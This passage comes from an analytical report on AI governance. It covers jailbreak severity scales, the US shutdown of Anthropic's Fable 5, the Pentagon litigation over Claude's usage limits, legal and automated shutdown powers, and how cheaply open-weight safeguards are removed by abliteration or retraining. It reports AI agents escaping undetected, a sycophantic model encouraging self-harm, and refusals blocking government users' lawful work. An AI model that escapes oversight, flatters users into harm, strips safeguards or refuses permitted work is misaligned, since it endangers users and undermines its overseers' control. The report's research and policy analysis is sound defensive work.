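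The new classifier, part of the settlement, flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. At launch, it had told Fortune (2026) that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without passing anything to Opus 4.8. In July Moussouris complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" stop defenders from finding flaws.

The shutdown also had a security downside. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the earlier Mythos Preview to identify 271 flaws that it later fixed in a single version. The order covered both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this example better supports restoring Mythos 5, because Anthropic's filters were meant to stop Fable 5 from finding the hardest flaws.

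### When zero is a reasonable demand

A regulator can reasonably demand zero failures if a single failure would be intolerable and the developer has a control that can meet the demand. For example, a developer can build a program that can never send more than $100 without approval. A filter on a general-purpose chatbot cannot meet the demand, because attackers can keep trying new phrasings and some kinds of perfect filter have been proven impossible.

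If no failures are acceptable and no control can prevent them all, the developer should not offer the capability. Anthropic partly followed this reasoning when it gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners. But restricting access isn't a guarantee either. Tom's Hardware reports that in April 2026 outsiders reached the restricted Mythos model using information from a data breach.

Preventing every bypass is different from preventing every disaster. Amazon's researchers found a bypass that led to no known harm, while an attacker could do serious harm with a model that has no guardrails. A ban on any bypass would also penalise companies whose models are tested more. Suppose a skilled tester has a 1% chance of finding a narrow bypass in a week. With ten testers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%, and with 300 it is about 95%. The most heavily tested model would fail first, even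 if it had the best safeguards. Companies would therefore have less reason to invite outsiders to test their models.

The AI security company 0DIN tried known jailbreaks on successive Anthropic models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 ended before 0DIN had finished testing, so 11 is a minimum. All three models would fail a zero-bypass standard, yet the order left Opus 4.8 on sale. It also left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale, although CNAS reports that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for it within six hours in April. Anthropic warned that such a standard would halt almost all new releases, which was fair if the government applied it to everyone.

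Anthropic's own test, whether a jailbreak is narrow or universal, also has a weakness. A narrow jailbreak is of limited use to an attacker who needs help with many different steps, as in most large cyberattacks, but its narrowness is much less reassuring when one answer is enough. A technique that worked only once could still do great damage if it revealed an unknown flaw in software that hospitals everywhere use.

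Amodei had also given officials reason to worry. The Decoder cites his 2023 remark that a jailbreak "could be life or death" if it bypassed safety measures for subjects such as biology. A company that describes the danger in those terms should expect questions about every bypass, and it needs a way to show outsiders which ones are minor.

### Grading jailbreaks

After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with partners such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things and add up the scores:

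| Factor | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do things that existing tools and models don't allow |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

A jailbreak that adds no capability is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would be. For any other jailbreak, the total score sets a minimum rating, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if a narrow technique reveals a critical flaw in widely used software. Letting assessors raise the rating addresses the weakness in the narrow-or-universal test.

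A jailbreak's capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero now because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 rates CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence but would rate far higher on Sacks's description, so the scale wouldn't have settled the argument by itself. But it shows that they disagree about whether the bypass let an attacker do something that other tools couldn't. Testers can check this by giving the same tasks, including hard ones, to several models. Anthropic said it had made such a comparison by the evening of 12 June, but CAISI would be a more credible judge than either Anthropic or Amazon.

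Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already possible. Companies also use marginal risk in their written policies. If a rival releases a model that finds difficult flaws for anyone who asks, the rating of a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in Fable 5 drops to zero. That rating is correct for a decision about Fable 5 alone, since withdrawing it would achieve little, but the total danger could grow with each release even if every new jailbreak is rated low.

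Techzine raises a different objection, that Anthropic was trying to write rules for the whole industry without OpenAI among its partners. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include both companies, published its own framework for grading jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that it scores factors similar to Anthropic's from zero to three and treats capability gain as the most important. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. OpenAI's involvement answers part of Techzine's objection, but developers still benefit from low scores for their own products.

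A severity rating also has to lead to a response. CNAS proposes that the government reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several companies and match its response to the risk, from requiring a patch, to limiting access to people with verified identities, to cutting off the public. Anthropic has promised to start work immediately on the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, but it set no comparable timetable for less serious ones. Agreed deadlines for each level would give officials a commitment to enforce, and developers would know beforehand what could take their models off the market. Under such rules, Anthropic would fix a bypass like Amazon's while the model stayed online, unless testers showed that it gave users the abilities Anthropic had tried to block. The government could then order a shutdown within hours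 and give its reasons.

Regulators would also have to repeat the assessment for each new version, because a newer model can be less resistant. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested each model with 15,652 automated attack attempts covering many kinds of harmful request. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges called the answer harmful. The attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.19% against its successor, Fable 5.1. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 5.76%. Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase.

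## Models that run on other parties' systems

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5, and the company withdrew the model for all users in about five hours. It could act that quickly because it controlled access to the model. Developers often lack that control. A cloud company may sell access to a model from its own servers, and a military customer may run a copy on a network with no outside connection. Some developers let anyone download a model and run it.

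The table lists what a developer can do in each case. "Verify" means checking that the people who use or run the model keep to the limits the developer set.

| Where the model runs | See use | Filter | Update | Withdraw | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, because it sees requests but not what people do with the answers |
| Cloud platform | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Yes, if the platform installs the new version | Yes, if the platform cooperates | Partly, from the platform's records |
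| Customer's isolated network | No | Only if the customer runs the filter | Only if the customer installs the new version | No, but it can stop supplying new versions | No |
| Downloaded copies | No | No, because users can leave filters out | It can publish a new version, but old copies remain | No | No |

These are technical powers, and a contract can add promises by whoever runs the model. The powers in the cloud row vary most, because the contract determines which company keeps the records, runs the filters and switches a model off.

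A developer that tests its own service learns little about the other arrangements. For example, a host that ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet without Anthropic's filters would lose the protection that cut successful jailbreaks from about 86% to 4.4% in the company's tests. A safety claim therefore has to include the arrangement as part of the setting E.

### Claude on classified networks

The best evidence about isolated networks comes from a lawsuit. Since March 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department, and Anthropic sued.

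The department argued, in part, that Anthropic could interfere with military operations. In *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic's lawyers told a federal appeals court in Washington that once Claude is in the department's classified environments, the company can't reach the model or see what the department does with it, and can't switch it off or change its behaviour. Anthropic can affect Claude only before the department starts using it, and the government tests each model before then.

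The government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The concession is significant because the government had strong reason to contest the point, whereas Anthropic, accused of having too much control, had a motive to understate it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard a parallel case in San Francisco, treated Anthropic's lack of back-door access as undisputed.

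Lin's ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), also describes three layers of protection on Claude and how they differ for the military:

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to follow human values and intentions | Also trained in, but adapted so that the model handles classified material |
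| Monitoring during use | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes step in | Records risk scores for prompts, which Anthropic can't read, and can't step in |
| Usage policy | Bans a range of uses | Bans fewer uses, and Anthropic can't enforce it by technical means |

Of the safeguards, only the training keeps working without the customer's help. The policy that applied to the department allowed it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Lin calls the policy "a purely contractual limit".

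Judging from the court record, Anthropic can't verify whether the department keeps to those two bans. The rule of three can't set an upper limit on the violation rate when a developer examines no uses, so any rate from 0% to 100% is consistent with what Anthropic has seen.

The bans could still have an effect, since a department that takes its contracts seriously may obey them, and a journalist or whistleblower may reveal a breach. But Anthropic can't offer the public its own evidence that Claude isn't guiding autonomous weapons, and can promise only that its contract forbids this.

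An audit could in principle provide better evidence. If the department let a security-cleared auditor draw 3,000 records at random, and none showed a violation, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all records did. But the auditor would need to recognise a violation from a single record, and mass surveillance could consist of millions of requests that each look like ordinary intelligence work. The department would also have to agree to the audit, and it had become suspicious of much milder scrutiny.

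### The Pentagon's objection

The US defence department had accepted Anthropic's limits for more than a year. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February.

Amodei had told the department that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. In the safety-claim template's terms, Anthropic was willing to vouch for Claude in many settings E but had no evidence to support a safety claim for autonomous weapons. "Any lawful use" would have extended E to everything the law allows, whether or not anyone had tested Claude for it.

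Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he cited the refusal, Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and weights, and an Anthropic executive's question about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record concerned Palantir, a software company that supplies the military, and the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

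A developer that can't see how its model is used has few ways to check whether its usage limits are followed, other than asking the people who run the model. Here the customer treated the question as a reason for distrust, so other developers may conclude that it is safer not to ask.

After the government dropped its claim about existing copies, its argument rested on future versions. Anthropic decides during training what each new Claude will refuse, and the department can't identify those decisions by examining the finished model. Whitford (2026), in *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation*, reports that the department justified the label by citing the opacity and pace of AI development and the loss of trust. At a hearing on 30 July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not properly evaluate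 them, according to Fortune (2026).

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on suspecting sabotage. He argues that if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology, commanders can't be sure what they can rely on. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

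Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have accepted the contract quietly and subverted the model in secret. Anthropic also pointed to the government's own testing. But even if Claude carried out 3,000 lawful test tasks without refusing any, it could still refuse one in 1,000, and some of those refusals might come at the worst moment. The department wanted something close to a guarantee that its AI would never refuse a lawful order, and testing can't provide that.

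Other suppliers can't prove that their models will never refuse the wrong request either. Even a rival that signs an "any lawful use" contract trains its model to refuse some requests. Lin notes that the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. This opacity is a good reason for the Pentagon to keep a second supplier and a way of working without AI. But it doesn't explain why the government considered only Anthropic a risk, so the government's case depended on trust.

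### The split between the courts

On 25 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the label by two votes to one (No. 26-1049). The department had acted under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains, which covers the danger that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it, for example to deny the government its use.

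Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company manipulates a model when it trains restrictions into it. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In response to the point about the missing kill switch, it cited future versions, since the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny.

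The majority also relied on experience, observing that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). One case in the court records involved the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer object that the court gave weight to such refusals even though Anthropic had resolved them. Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

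The majority is right about the technology. A developer with no access to a deployed copy still shapes it through training, and a customer who wants up-to-date models has to accept the developer's next round of training. But the legal reading has odd results. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, written for government contractors, points out that this reading could cover any software company that can push an update or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Almost every modern software supplier can do both.

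Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law covers only subversive and deceptive acts. She wrote that it was not meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right about the effect, the ruling will discourage developers from setting any limits on military use, including limits based on test results.

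Lin had reached the opposite result on 27 August, when she set aside a second label that the department had imposed under a different law, which covers only sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of that narrower law, but the two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and noted that days before applying the label Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The appeals court found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and that the company's views on AI regulation had played no part.

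Lin's account fits the timing better. The department kept using Claude for months after calling it a danger, and it kept negotiating with Anthropic. A customer that expected sabotage would be unlikely to do either. But her ruling doesn't remove the label imposed under the 2018 law, because Congress gave only the Washington court the power to review that label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon and its contractors have to keep Claude out of the department's work.

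### Testimony to British MPs

On the day Anthropic filed that request, a House of Commons committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the safety of their AI agents. Among other things, it asked what they would do if Britain's intelligence agencies or the UK AI Security Institute warned that a model was dangerous.

According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's report *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the company would immediately check a warning that a model was dangerous. If OpenAI controlled the model, it could pause deployment or training, or decide not to release it, but he said it doesn't always control models that others make available. Lord Booth-Smith, who holds the equivalent post at Anthropic, said the company would withdraw a model if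 an agency presented convincing evidence of danger. He too said that the power to switch a model off depends on who makes it available.

Both promises depend on the company controlling the copy of the model in question. Anthropic's also depends on the company finding the evidence convincing, and the argument over Fable 5 in June showed how far a developer and a government can disagree about that. Neither witness is reported to have said what share of use falls outside that control, and MPs would need the figure to judge how much the promises cover.

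Duff Gordon's clearest example of control came from before a release. LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told* reports that OpenAI had scrapped its GPT-6.1 Astra model because, in his words, "it didn't refuse enough". Before release, a developer usually holds every copy and has all five powers in the table. Each later arrangement it agrees to can remove some of those powers, so it needs the strongest evidence for the copies it will be least able to correct.

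Booth-Smith told the committee that Anthropic believed its deployed models were safe and had "mitigations in place". He may have had the company's own service in mind. Claude Gov is deployed too, but its monitoring can't stop anything and Anthropic can't see the results. A statement about "our deployed models" needs to specify which mitigations apply to each deployment.

### Legal powers to shut a model down

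Some legislators want the power to order a shutdown themselves, which the European Union already has. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers units that customers already have. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has used the power, because its AI Office publishes nothing about it.

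The power to order a model withdrawn from sale applies to models on the market. OpenAI says the model behind the July break-in at Hugging Face was internal and had never been on sale, so it is unclear whether even the EU's duty to report serious incidents applied. A withdrawal order would have been little use against an unreleased model that had escaped from a test.

The United States has no general power of this kind. In June it relied on export controls. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) treats that episode as further evidence that companies and officials need a more stable system of regulation. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order a company to shut down a model after certain incidents. The bill, still pending in the House in September, is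 meant for models that put human life or the economy at risk, according to Reuters' *OpenAI is building 'automated shutdown' capabilities for AI tools*.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an emergency power to shut down a malfunctioning model. The British government rejected the idea in September. Its spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026).

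This is a good answer to anyone who expects a British switch to protect Britain from every model in the world, but a weak one to Clement-Jones. If a model running in a British data centre were disrupting hospitals, it would be useful for the government to stop that copy even if others kept running abroad. This power would give partial control, as do laws that require factories to have emergency stop buttons.

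An order to a developer can achieve only what the developer is able to do. Suppose that a model handles 100 million requests a day, of which 80 million go through the developer's own service, 19 million through cloud platforms and 1 million through customers' isolated networks. Someone discovers a dangerous flaw, and officials order a shutdown. The developer stops its own service in half an hour, the platforms take two days, and the customers take 180 days. The flawed model then answers this many more requests:

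| Where the model runs | Requests per day | Time to stop | Requests answered after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 80 million | 30 minutes | 1.7 million |
| Cloud platforms | 19 million | 2 days | 38 million |
| Isolated networks | 1 million | 180 days | 180 million |

The isolated networks have 1% of the traffic and about 82% of the exposure. The 180-day figure is the longest time the Pentagon gave itself in March to remove Anthropic's products, just after declaring them a risk to national security. The Pentagon was replacing a supplier, and would presumably move much faster if a model were doing harm. But a shutdown isn't complete until the slowest host has carried it out, and a law that applies only to developers sets no deadline for hosts.

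### Automated shutdown

OpenAI is trying to make shutdown faster on systems it does control. In a letter to members of Congress Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, the company said its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities. It plans monitoring with several levels of response, and eventually wants the system to stop severe misbehaviour with no human involved. For now, automatic alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

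The 30-minute rule has a sensible default, because staff who aren't sure pause the agent instead of letting it continue. But the rule applies only after an alert, and in July nobody noticed when OpenAI's agents broke out for a second time. OpenAI hasn't shown how many such cases its current monitors would catch, and it refused to give Casar and Matsui the logs of the July attack. Casar called the refusal "deeply concerning".

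False alarms are the main obstacle to removing people from the process. Suppose OpenAI runs a million agent tasks a day and ten of them go seriously wrong. A monitor that catches nine of these and wrongly flags one harmless task in 10,000 will raise about 109 alerts a day, of which only nine are real. Stopping 100 harmless tasks a day would do little harm, but shutting down the whole service at every alert would make it useless. Automation is therefore easiest to justify for stopping a single task, and people will probably keep making the decision to stop an entire model for longer.

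None of this applies to copies on other parties' systems. To extend automatic shutdown to them, a developer would have to build a remote kill switch, which Anthropic told the court it doesn't have. Michael's memorandum treated even the possibility of Anthropic stopping Claude from working as a danger to the military, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act assumes that companies can stop their models on command.

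The host, rather than the developer, could control the off switch. The Pentagon can already turn off its own copies of Claude, but it depends on Anthropic to tell it about newly discovered faults. A law could require developers to warn every host within a set time, and require hosts to act on the warning and confirm that they did. Developers would gain some of the verification they now lack, and customers would keep control of their own operations. This would require a list of everyone who runs the model, which a developer can compile for its cloud partners and military customers but not for a model that anyone can download.

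## Experiments on models anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify, so its developer has no control over the copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies would still work even if OpenAI stopped offering the file.

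This changes the system S in the safety claim. S can't be just the model as released, because users can leave out the filters and retrain the rest. The developer has to claim either that the safeguards will survive deliberate attempts to remove them, or that the model wouldn't do serious harm even without them. Casper and colleagues say that enough retraining on enough data can undo the safeguards on any model, so a developer who claims they will survive has to specify how much an attacker would need to spend to remove them. For example, a developer might claim that nobody can get weapons instructions out of the model for less than $100,000 in data and computing.

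Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks, depending on the ability, according to Bengio and colleagues. If that gap holds, the abilities that Anthropic put behind filters in June 2026 will be available in downloadable models between September 2026 and June 2027. In October the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights by 4 November, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express. O'Brien (2026), an AI safety researcher, describes it as level with Anthropic's Fable on benchmarks, though a reader replied that it was not that good.

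### How cheaply people remove refusals

Casper and colleagues cite experiments going back to 2023 in which a little further training, sometimes on harmless material, weakened a model's refusals. Removing refusals used to take expertise, but by 2026 free software could automate most of the process, often through abliteration, which alters the weights so that the model stops refusing. Financial Times reporters used such software to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic's testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the filters on its own service.

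Few people need to run the software themselves, because they can download models that others have already altered. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The maker of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to produce more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads between them, or about 3,700 per model. These counts don't measure how many people used the models to do harm, but they show that one person's work can serve thousands of others. If someone pays $100,000 to remove a safeguard and uploads the result for 10,000 others to use, the average cost is about $10 per user.

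In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusals survive nine kinds of tampering in 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method. An automatic grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly they complied. The researchers counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Within that limit, all 21 models could still reach a harmfulness score above 0.74.

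The 10% limit matters because some attacks damage the model. When the researchers dropped the limit and made Qwen3-8B as compliant as they could, its accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. A model that complies with every request but has lost most of its knowledge is less dangerous than its harmfulness score suggests. The two larger models the researchers tried were no more resistant to attack. Under one attack, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

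Five of the 21 models had extra training meant to resist tampering, and most of it made little difference. The best of the five defences lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it had also cut the model's accuracy on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned another defence, Booster, for a weak attack that used few training steps and little harmful data, and it cut one model's harmfulness score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every score was at least 0.82. A developer who tested only the weak attack could publish a true claim that would mislead anyone worried about a determined attacker.

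Such misleading results seem to be common. Casper and colleagues found that researchers often report that their own defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of defences, the best last for several hundred training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

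Refusal training teaches a model not to pass on dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried instead to keep models from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons.

Their software searched every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two of them. The stricter version of the filter threw out the rest. In the milder version, a small language model read the flagged documents meant for the last stage of training and kept those that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

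O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. They had to remove many questions first, because always choosing the longest of the four answers got 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a harder version, in which the models judged each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of other subjects.

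The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by retraining them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. This was more than ten times as much hostile retraining as earlier defences had withstood. The filtered models learned some of this knowledge, but still had much less of it than the unfiltered model. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't teach them the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous topics.

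The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 an hour per chip. That price is no barrier, so the protection depends on how hard it is to collect suitable text and how much more retraining an attacker is willing to do. Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear how much of an obstacle collecting the text would be.

Filtering also does nothing about information that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so they tried combining the two methods:

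| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the missing material | Largely held | Failed much sooner | Largely held |
| Putting the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held | Held |
| Retraining, then putting the answer in the prompt | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The two methods have different weaknesses, which is what a developer wants from layered safeguards. But an attacker who has the model's weights can remove one layer and then get around the other without anyone monitoring the attempts.

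In a statement from the University of Oxford, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment supports a narrower claim about one model, one amount of retraining and one kind of test.

O'Brien now thinks the paper may have been too optimistic, and worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. The paper argued in 2025 that supplying text in the prompt wasn't a serious danger, since anyone who could find the text could read it without the model's help. O'Brien has since rejected this argument because AI agents now save even experts a great deal of work.

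Results elsewhere have been mixed. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as the comparable o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and parts of words instead of whole documents, and found that filtering works better on larger models. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

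A much larger model might work out the missing knowledge from the chemistry and biology it still has. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, and experiments on models as small as those in *Deep Ignorance* can't settle it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many parameters as those models.

Moonshot filtered hacking material, rather than biology, out of K3.1 Pro's training data and removed related exercises from its later training. On the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Hacking is hard to filter because programmers need much of the same knowledge to write secure code. Moonshot tested both models as it had trained them, and someone who retrained K3.1 Pro on hacking material could narrow the gap.

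Researchers are trying to go beyond filtering. *DETER* (2026) examines whether developers can use the dangerous text itself, during the main training, to make a model harder to retrain on that subject. The study of protein models measures how much computing it takes to recover a lost ability. A developer would need this kind of figure to quantify its safety claim.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

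A developer who doubts that any safeguard will last can try to show that the model is safe enough without one. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues made the model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a model like it from scratch.

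The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without reducing its other abilities. They then gave one version a web browser and trained it on biology problems, and trained another on 264 hacking puzzles. They used OpenAI's own training system, which is probably better than anything most attackers have.

Under OpenAI's risk policy, a model's biological capability is "High" if it would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues had no direct way to measure this, so they compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below High. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On a set of outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored 3 to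 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model, even when R1 could browse the web.

Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. The original and retrained versions both scored zero on simulated computer networks unless they had hints, and most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would risk detection.

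According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High. The model card also says that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. These claims are about the model without its safeguards, so removing its refusals would not refute them. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published such retraining tests before release.

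### What the reviewers questioned

METR (2025) reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI asked only for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR made 17, and OpenAI says it adopted nine, though METR's table adds up to eight. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of these and part of the sixth.

The unfinished one concerned what counts as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry before the tests, but it didn't share them or the reasons for them. This makes the comparison with o3 hard to interpret. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold because o3 had beaten the experts' scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. If gpt-oss can match o3 and o3 is only just below the threshold, a small improvement in retraining could take gpt-oss over it, but outsiders can't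 tell how much improvement that would require.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that secrecy about such tests can keep dangerous information from spreading but also prevents others from checking the tests. Publishing a pass mark would reveal much less than publishing the questions.

METR also noted that OpenAI hadn't asked it to consider an organisation with more funding than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the new version. People with far smaller budgets could start from that version, so the most capable organisation that shares its work matters more than the typical attacker.

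Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps. They had relatively little specialist training data, used simple tools, and didn't try putting back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models. This errs on the side of caution, because it understates what those models could do and so makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

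### How long the comparison lasts

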